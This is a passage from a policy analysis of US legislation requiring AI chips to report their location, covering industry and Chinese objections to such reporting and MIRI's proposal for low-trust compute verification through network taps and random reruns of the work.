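The best-known flaw in Clipper concerned a block of data that each chip sent at the start of a call. Investigators needed this block to recover the call's key, so the receiving chip would not work without a valid one. But it tested the block with only a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, in about 65,000 attempts, which would take less than an hour. The call would still be encrypted, but the government could not decrypt it.

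Blaze's attack on Clipper helped users escape surveillance, not outsiders listen to calls. An operator who falsifies a chip's reports has much the same aim as those users, so the attack is a better warning about weak tamper detection than about hackers. The signatures in chip attestation are far too long to guess in this way, though an operator might still extract the signing key.

The danger of central control depends on what the central organization stores:

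| System | What the central organization stores | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Both halves of every chip's secret key, at two agencies | Decrypt intercepted calls |
| Signed reports and location checks | Chips' public keys and approximate locations | Learn where the chips are |
| Usage licenses | The private key that signs licenses | Let chips run without the issuer's approval |

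The comparison therefore fits usage licenses better than location checks, because a license issuer holds a secret that gives it power over a whole fleet of chips. It also fits the commercial problem, since foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could listen to, and some may feel the same about a chip that reports to it.

### Lost sales abroad

The US administration wants other countries to rely on American AI hardware. Transformer describes the argument that a tracking requirement could drive them away. If enough buyers switched to untracked chips, the United States would lose the sales and the tracking information. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to pass a defense bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

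How many buyers would leave depends on how good the alternatives are, and neither side seems to have measured it. The June text tries to limit the damage. Commerce would compare foreign chips with American ones every year and could waive the requirements, but only if it made three findings:

- The requirements place an undue burden on US competitiveness.
- They are inconsistent with national security interests.
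- Existing export control powers cannot deal with the supply of foreign chips that fall outside the rules.

It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The test is so demanding that chipmakers could not count on quick relief.

The bill might also increase some sales. Commerce would have to tell Congress whether it recommends looser export rules for chips that have security mechanisms. A buyer who currently struggles to get an export license might rather have a chip that reports its location than no chip.

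Nvidia's recent conduct weakens the claim that customers will not accept tracking. Reber's statement contrasted built-in controls with monitoring software that customers use with their knowledge and consent. Nvidia now plans to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for specialist cloud companies abroad. According to Faisal, it can track processors for US government audits. A condition of sale is less voluntary than the arrangement Reber described, but Nvidia presumably expects most of these customers to accept it.

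Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether or not someone later smuggles it. If smugglers moved 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, at an assumed $30,000 each, those sales were worth $13.5 billion. Nvidia would have lost less than that under better enforcement, because it could have sold many of those chips to other customers when supply was short. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight an earlier export bill of his. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at the same hearing that smugglers are taking computers with its chips into China.

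Companies that make tracking technology wrote in support of the Act in June 2026, and a mandate would bring them customers. Nvidia could also benefit if its own software became the usual way to comply, since rivals would have to build an equivalent. Other supporters mainly have policy goals. FDD Action (2026), a national security advocacy group, endorsed the bill as part of what it calls an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party.

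### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had asked lawmakers for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before they introduced any such law.

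The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the trade associations' position a Catch-22 because they want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first, but oppose the law that would lead companies to deploy it that widely. The group points to working prototypes on H100 chips and quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop." In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia had built an optional version and demonstrated it privately.

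On November 12, 2026, MIT Technology Review published Foster's account of what Nvidia had told him in private, in *Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling*. According to Newsroom America's summary of the article, Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him the company could implement the bill's measures. He recalled that when he raised technical safeguards, they replied "yeah, of course we can do this," but they never confirmed it in writing.

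The account comes only from Foster, who is one of the bill's lead sponsors. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for comment or confirmation. But Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, as Reuters noted in 2025, so he is less likely than most lawmakers to have misunderstood a technical answer. His account is also consistent with the report that Nvidia had built a location feature.

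Foster and the association could both be right if they have different tasks in mind. Software can probably show whether a cooperative customer's chip is in Malaysia or China. It is much harder to build a system that works on millions of chips, in every country, against owners who are trying to defeat it, and nobody has demonstrated one.

The bill would require the easier task first. Commerce could require only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The department could begin with a few countries where smuggling is common and measure how often the checks fail. Those results would provide some of the evidence the trade associations want, without the wait for a worldwide trial.

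Other critics think Congress has already given the industry too much. Rehman notes that the deadline for the first mechanisms has grown from 180 days to a year. The original bill said Commerce "shall" require stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate, while the March version says "may." Commerce could take two years to study them and two more to require them. Chips exported during those four years would not need the stronger mechanisms unless someone later re-exported or transferred them. Rehman assumes that industry pressure caused the delays but gives no direct evidence.

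### What compliance would cost

In its 2025 letter, the industry called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and warned that they might cost too much and still fail to stop smuggling. Published estimates cover only parts of the cost. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

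The office also expects that companies without an export license would spend less than $214 million a year to supply information to Commerce. That figure is a legal threshold, so the actual cost could be far lower. But the estimate leaves out the cost of anything a company must do to obtain or keep an export license, because federal budget law does not treat license conditions as mandates. Most spending on security mechanisms would probably be to meet those conditions, so the estimate doesn't show that the bill would be cheap for chipmakers.

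The servers for location checks would be a small part of the total cost. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that they would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year if the system covered a million chips. Customers would also have to change their firewalls and pay staff to answer false alarms. Since breaking the new rules would violate US export control law, companies would probably spend heavily on lawyers and record keeping too.

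Ten employees may not be enough for the Commerce Department to investigate suspicious location checks. If the checks produced 10,000 suspicious results a year, each employee would have 1,000 cases, or about four every working day. The Congressional Budget Office expects the same ten people to write regulations, process license applications and look for unlicensed exporters. Without more staff, many cases would go unexamined, and chipmakers could fairly complain that they were paying for reports that weren't being read.

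### Customer privacy and government access

A cloud company may not want its competitors, or a foreign government, to know how many chips it has and where they are. Under the June text, Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip the bill covers. It could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling, distributing or guarding the chips.

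Rehman wants this record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty on AI. That is a reasonable goal for an overseer, but to a customer worried about surveillance, it is an example of data collected for one purpose being used for another.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that chips already transmit extensive temperature and power readings, so adding location would require little technical change. This answers the feasibility objection better than it answers the privacy objection. Operators collect those readings to run their own data centers, and an operator who shares them with Nvidia has not agreed to share them with a government. Still, a check that shows only which country a chip is in reveals much less about a customer's work than minute-by-minute power readings do.

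The June text has only general protections for privacy. Commerce would have to consult the industry and outside experts so that the mechanisms follow best practices. It would also have to explain how the rules apply in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad. It would have to prioritize reducing confidentiality risks when considering stronger mechanisms, but not for the first ones. The text sets no limit on what readings a mechanism may collect or how long Commerce may keep its records. Congress could add both limits without making location checks less effective.

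### Expansion into remote control

The chip industry's fear that reporting will lead to remote control has some basis in Foster's plans. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The current bill does not require blocking unlicensed chips. But according to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year, which would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs.

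Supporters can point to the bill's clause on kill switches and geofencing. CSIS, a Washington think tank, analyzed an earlier draft in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It says the draft would prohibit features that could disable a chip without due process and would postpone more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

The June clause prevents anyone from reading the bill as an instruction to require a kill switch, but it does not clearly forbid Commerce from choosing to require one. Under the bill, Commerce "may" require stronger mechanisms after its study, and a lawyer could argue that this is permission rather than an instruction, so the clause does not cover it. A court might read the clause more broadly. Congress could settle the matter by stating that Commerce may not require remote shutdown or geofencing under the Act.

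Even an explicit ban would only be a legal barrier. Nvidia can already change how its chips behave through signed firmware, which could also deliver usage licenses like those Petrie proposed. Location checks would therefore add little to Nvidia's technical power over its chips. But they would give the government a list of which chips are where, which would make it easier to shut down a particular company's or country's chips if a later law allowed it.

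### Design choices that answer particular objections

Someone who objects to remote shutdown may have no quarrel with reports, while someone who objects to government access may be content to send the same reports to Nvidia. These objections call for different changes:

| Objection | Design choice that helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Any reporting | Collect only identity, firmware measurements and country, using software whose code is public | The software may have flaws, and the reports reveal the size of the fleet |
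| A legal mandate | Accept inspections as an alternative, and start with high-risk regions | Honest companies in those regions still pay |
| Government access | Have an independent organization run the servers and pass on only unresolved failures | A later law or court order could demand the rest |
| Remote shutdown | Use software that cannot change the chip's settings, and ban shutdown requirements by law | A firmware update could add the function if the law changed |

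Some of these choices would make smuggling easier to hide. A company that planned to divert chips would prefer scheduled inspections to frequent location checks, so Commerce should not let high-risk buyers choose between them. If an independent organization reported to Commerce only the failures it could not resolve, Commerce might miss a pattern of small anomalies across several companies. An auditor with access to all the records could look for such patterns without giving Commerce the customers' data.

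A more obvious drawback of giving up remote shutdown is that a smuggled chip would keep working after a failed check. Investigators would still have to find it, possibly in a country that refuses to help. Foster's planned licensing bill could stop such a chip from working once its license ran out, but it would also create the central control that Reber warns about in his Clipper comparison.

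## Objections from foreign governments and terms they might accept

China objected to reporting features in US chips before any law required them. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator told the company to explain "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip and submit supporting documents.

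The regulator made little evidence public. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. It did not describe a flaw in the H20 or a test of the chip. If the experts were right, Nvidia could have built such features, but that doesn't show that it put them in the H20, and Nvidia denied doing so.

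US policy seems to have prompted the summons. A week earlier, the White House's AI Action Plan had proposed exploring location verification for advanced chips, and Geopolitechs considers such plans the regulator's main reason for acting. On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security had also warned that foreign manufacturers might control devices through hidden functions, and suggested using Chinese chips for sensitive work.

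A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much bigger threat. The regulator opened one into Micron, a US memory chip maker, in March 2023, and Micron failed it less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

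### From warnings to import limits

In August 2025, an account linked to China's state broadcaster claimed that hardware backdoors could allow "remote shutdown" of Nvidia's chips. The Sun (Malaysia) reported that the newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs." Chinese authorities also discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

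The same month, news broke that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some chip shipments. Reuters' *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking* (2025) reports that the state news agency Xinhua accused the United States of the "instincts of a surveillance empire." The trackers show that US agencies were willing to track chips without telling the buyers, and a denial from Nvidia can't rule out such tracking. They are not evidence of a hidden function in the H20, because they were in the shipments, not in the chips themselves.

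The United States cleared exports of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, and China responded with its own restrictions. In January 2026, China planned to let companies buy the chip for commercial use but to bar the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises from buying it, The Decoder reported. By July, China planned to allow its largest AI companies fewer than 200,000 chips in total, according to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026). The companies would be able to use the chips only for training on public data. The first deliveries arrived in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

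In early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On November 18, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling the chips to China.

China probably has more than one motive for these limits. Fear that the chips could leak information or stop working would explain keeping them away from soldiers, officials and customer data. It explains the cap on numbers less well, since an H200 doesn't become riskier when a company buys more of them. Trivium China notes that the cap protects Chinese chipmakers from competition. If that is also a motive, better security assurances would remove only part of China's resistance.

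China's official statements in 2026 have mostly been about trade. In July, a Chinese embassy spokesperson responded to the plan to add the Chip Security Act to the defense bill by telling the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, Chow reported. In November, China's commerce ministry responded to a new US rule on exports and remote access by threatening countermeasures to protect its "national sovereignty, security and development interests," according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In the quoted remarks, neither the spokesperson nor the ministry objected specifically to chips that report on themselves.

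The new rule also affects countries other than its main target. It requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the Commerce Department said pose an "unacceptable risk of diversion," according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). One aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*.

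A Malaysian data center might accept regular reports to Washington if they helped it get a license. But a location report doesn't show who is renting a chip, so Washington might also ask for customer records. The Malaysian government could reasonably object to that more strongly than to a location check. China has less to gain from reporting, because no report from a chip in China can satisfy a rule meant to keep the chip out of the country.

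### What a government risks by accepting reports

Even a short report can reveal military activity. If the number of chips at a weapons laboratory rose from 2,000 to 10,000, a foreign overseer would know within a day that the laboratory had started a large project. Commercial secrets are at risk too, because the overseer's government might pass information to its own companies.

Licenses create a more direct dependence on the United States. If chips needed a new license from Washington every seven days, a dispute could leave a country's data centers idle within a week. That possibility would give Washington leverage in any negotiation, even if the country's government didn't believe the United States planned to withhold licenses.

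Reports and location checks can't stop a chip, but a firmware update could add that ability later. A government could refuse updates during a crisis, though its chips would then keep any security holes the updates were meant to fix. The government also couldn't rule out a shutdown function already in the hardware.

Nvidia cannot provide the proof People's Daily asked for, because nobody knows how to prove that a modern GPU lacks such a function. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, describes how researchers made a malicious circuit by changing only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. They added no components and left the layout alone, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. The paper also notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build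 electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Western governments have made similar arguments about Chinese equipment. In 2020, Britain ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. In 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries. The report relied on unnamed sources who did not identify the manufacturers, so the public could hardly check this claim any better than China's claim about the H20. An undocumented communication device is more suspicious than a reporting program with public source code, but in both cases a buyer has to worry that a foreign supplier could use a maintenance connection for something else.

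Britain had first tried inspecting Huawei's products. From 2010, security-cleared staff examined them at a center that Huawei paid for and British officials oversaw. In 2018, the center's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff couldn't confirm that the software on the equipment came from the source code they had read. Inspectors of Nvidia's firmware could run into the same problem.

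### Terms that might reduce the risks

Reciprocal reporting would answer the complaint that only one side has to reveal anything. It doesn't suit export controls, which are meant to restrict only one side, but it would make more sense in a treaty that limited AI development in both the United States and China. The United States would then have to let China receive reports from American data centers, and would have to decide whether to believe reports signed with keys that Huawei had put in its own chips.

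**A neutral verifier** could keep the reports from a rival country, as the IAEA keeps much of what it learns about nuclear sites confidential. The verifier would need protection from both countries' intelligence services, and it would depend on chipmakers for reference values unless it could examine the firmware itself.

Open firmware would help with that, provided the verifier could build it from the published code and get the same hash that the chip reports. A matching hash would avoid the problem at the British center. But publishing the firmware would reveal nothing about the silicon, and Nvidia might refuse to publish code that its competitors could study.

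**Splitting license keys among states** could stop one government from disabling chips alone, but a majority rule needs at least three signatories. If only two rival states held keys, each could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign, so they would have to agree on a third.

**Sharing only verdicts, not raw data,** would hide most details of the operator's work, but the foreign government would have to trust an on-site verifier that the operator might tamper with.

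**Agreed limits on use** might forbid either side from using the reports for sanctions, military targeting or commercial advantage. Neither side could check that the other was complying, because the sender of a file can't see when it is read. A government should therefore disclose only what it is willing to let a rival keep. China's plan to limit H200s to public data follows the same logic, because chips that process only public data have no secrets to leak.

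### MIRI's proposal for verification with little trust

Most of these terms still require one side to trust a chip that the other side made. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organization, recommends giving up on general-purpose chips that two rivals could both trust. Instead, MIRI's proposed system would monitor the cables around existing servers:

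1. The operator groups its servers inside a perimeter and connects them to the outside only through monitored cables. Devices called network taps copy the traffic on those cables and hash it.
2. The taps send the hashes out over optical fiber, and the operator and the foreign verifier both store them. Only the operator keeps the traffic itself.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching traffic into a separate group of computers, isolated from the outside but in the same building.
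4. These computers check the traffic against the hashes, reconstruct the AI work and run it again to see whether they get the same result.
5. If the work follows the agreed rules, the computers release a very short verdict, perhaps just the hashes they checked.

Each country runs the checks on computers it trusts, and a third party supplies another set. The computers release information only if all their verdicts match. The heavy computing can still run on an ordinary AI chip that nobody trusts. A small, simple device gives the chip the input but not the operator's claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't just repeat that answer.

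The operator must also check that the verifier's equipment doesn't leak the operator's secrets. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the equipment sends. The operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that the equipment sent nothing else. It then converts the light signal to electricity and back, which removes any information hidden in the light itself. A second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's equipment, which can confirm that the operator didn't change the message.

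Both countries therefore need to trust only a few simple parts, such as splitters, data diodes and enclosures. The simplest splitter is two or more glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

Missing data would be a warning here too, because an operator who switched off a tap would leave a gap in the hashes. To hide the gap, the operator would have to make the tap send false hashes that matched believable traffic, and that traffic would have to produce the right results when the checking computers reran the work.

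The verifier wouldn't need to rerun everything. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a site's AI jobs breaks the rules and the verifier reruns 3,000 jobs chosen at random. It has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one forbidden job, assuming it would recognize one. Cankaya argues that this can deter an operator who wants to stay hidden if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

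With only a 10 percent chance of detection, the cost would have to be more than ten times the gain.

A technical fault could look like cheating. If 1 rerun in 100,000 failed because of such a fault, 3,000 reruns a day would produce a false mismatch about once a month. Cankaya wants the two countries to agree beforehand on steps for finding the cause, but doesn't specify them. The countries would also have to limit how many faults they tolerate, because a malicious checking device could leak one bit of information each time it deliberately caused a fault.

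### What the proposal gains and the access it needs

The system doesn't rely solely on a chip's signing key, so an operator who extracted the key or rewired the chip would still have to explain the traffic. The system would also cover older chips that can't sign reports, and it doesn't need a license that could expire during a crisis.

| | Reports signed by chips | MIRI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
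| Main evidence | Identity and firmware measurements | Hashes of network traffic, with random reruns of the work |
| What both countries must trust | The chipmaker's hardware, keys and reference values | Splitters, data diodes and enclosures that both can inspect |
| Effect of a stolen chip key | The operator can forge reports | Other checks remain |
| What the foreign verifier receives | Signed reports or verdicts | Hashes and short verdicts |
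| Physical access | Occasional inspections | Guarded equipment, constant monitoring and random inspections |

The last row is the main burden. The two sides would have to track everyone who enters or leaves the data center and which devices they touch. Sensors would monitor for suspicious radio or sound signals, and cameras or guards would protect the taps and their cables. Inspectors would examine random samples of the equipment, and might take a splitter or diode to a laboratory at short notice. They wouldn't need to inspect the silicon of every AI chip, which would save much work. But a government that refuses foreign inspectors today would probably dislike this arrangement too.

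Cankaya expects acceptance to depend on the system costing less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The aim is to install it within weeks or months, mostly with parts that companies already sell. That would be much faster than waiting for new AI chips, but the cost and installation time are targets, and nobody has built the full system. The taps would also need a filter to remove information hidden in the format or timing of network traffic. Researchers have built one on a programmable switch, but not the more tamper-resistant version that Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need.

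Training would be harder to monitor than inference. For inference, a perimeter might contain a few hundred accelerators, and inspectors could work out most of what the chips were doing from the requests and answers that cross it. A large training run keeps far more chips in constant contact, so the perimeter would have to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps would have to handle much faster internal connections.

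The taps could also miss work that never crossed the perimeter. Cankaya proposes an optional test that fills the servers' memory with random data and requests pieces of it under a deadline, which leaves no room for a hidden model. The test would take tens of minutes for the fast memory in a group of servers and hours for their built-in drives. Nobody has yet shown that such a test can reliably distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's.

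The system is also designed to do more than detect tampering. Cankaya wants to verify rules about which models a country runs and what it uses them for, and argues that total computing figures are too coarse for this. A treaty that limited only the size of training runs might need less evidence. The two countries could then drop some of the monitoring, which would reduce the risk to their secrets.

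### Objections that would remain

| Objection | Terms that help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reports expose military or commercial work | Verdicts without raw data, a neutral verifier | Fleet sizes and locations, and whatever an inspector sees |
| A foreign issuer controls licenses | Split keys, or monitoring without licenses | Deadlock or mutual shutdown if only two rivals hold keys |
| Someone could shut chips down in a crisis | Open firmware, control over updates, isolated networks | A shutdown function already in the hardware |
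| Nobody can prove that a chip has no hidden function | MIRI's proposal, which assumes that chips may be hostile | Access for guards and inspectors, and trust in each side's own computers |
| The rules are one-sided | Reciprocal reporting | Export controls, which are one-sided by design |

MIRI's proposal would help with the fear of shutdown in a way that chip reports can't. If a site's AI chips could reach the outside only through a few filtered cables, a foreign government would find it harder to send them a hidden command. But a chip could still contain a timer that stopped it on a certain date. A fault in the filter could also cut off the servers, because all their traffic would pass through it.

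None of these terms would address a data center that one side never declared, because the taps work only where someone has installed them.

The two governments have taken only small steps toward such an agreement. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). A safety channel would at least give the two countries somewhere to discuss a joint trial of network taps, perhaps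 at a small civilian data center in each country.
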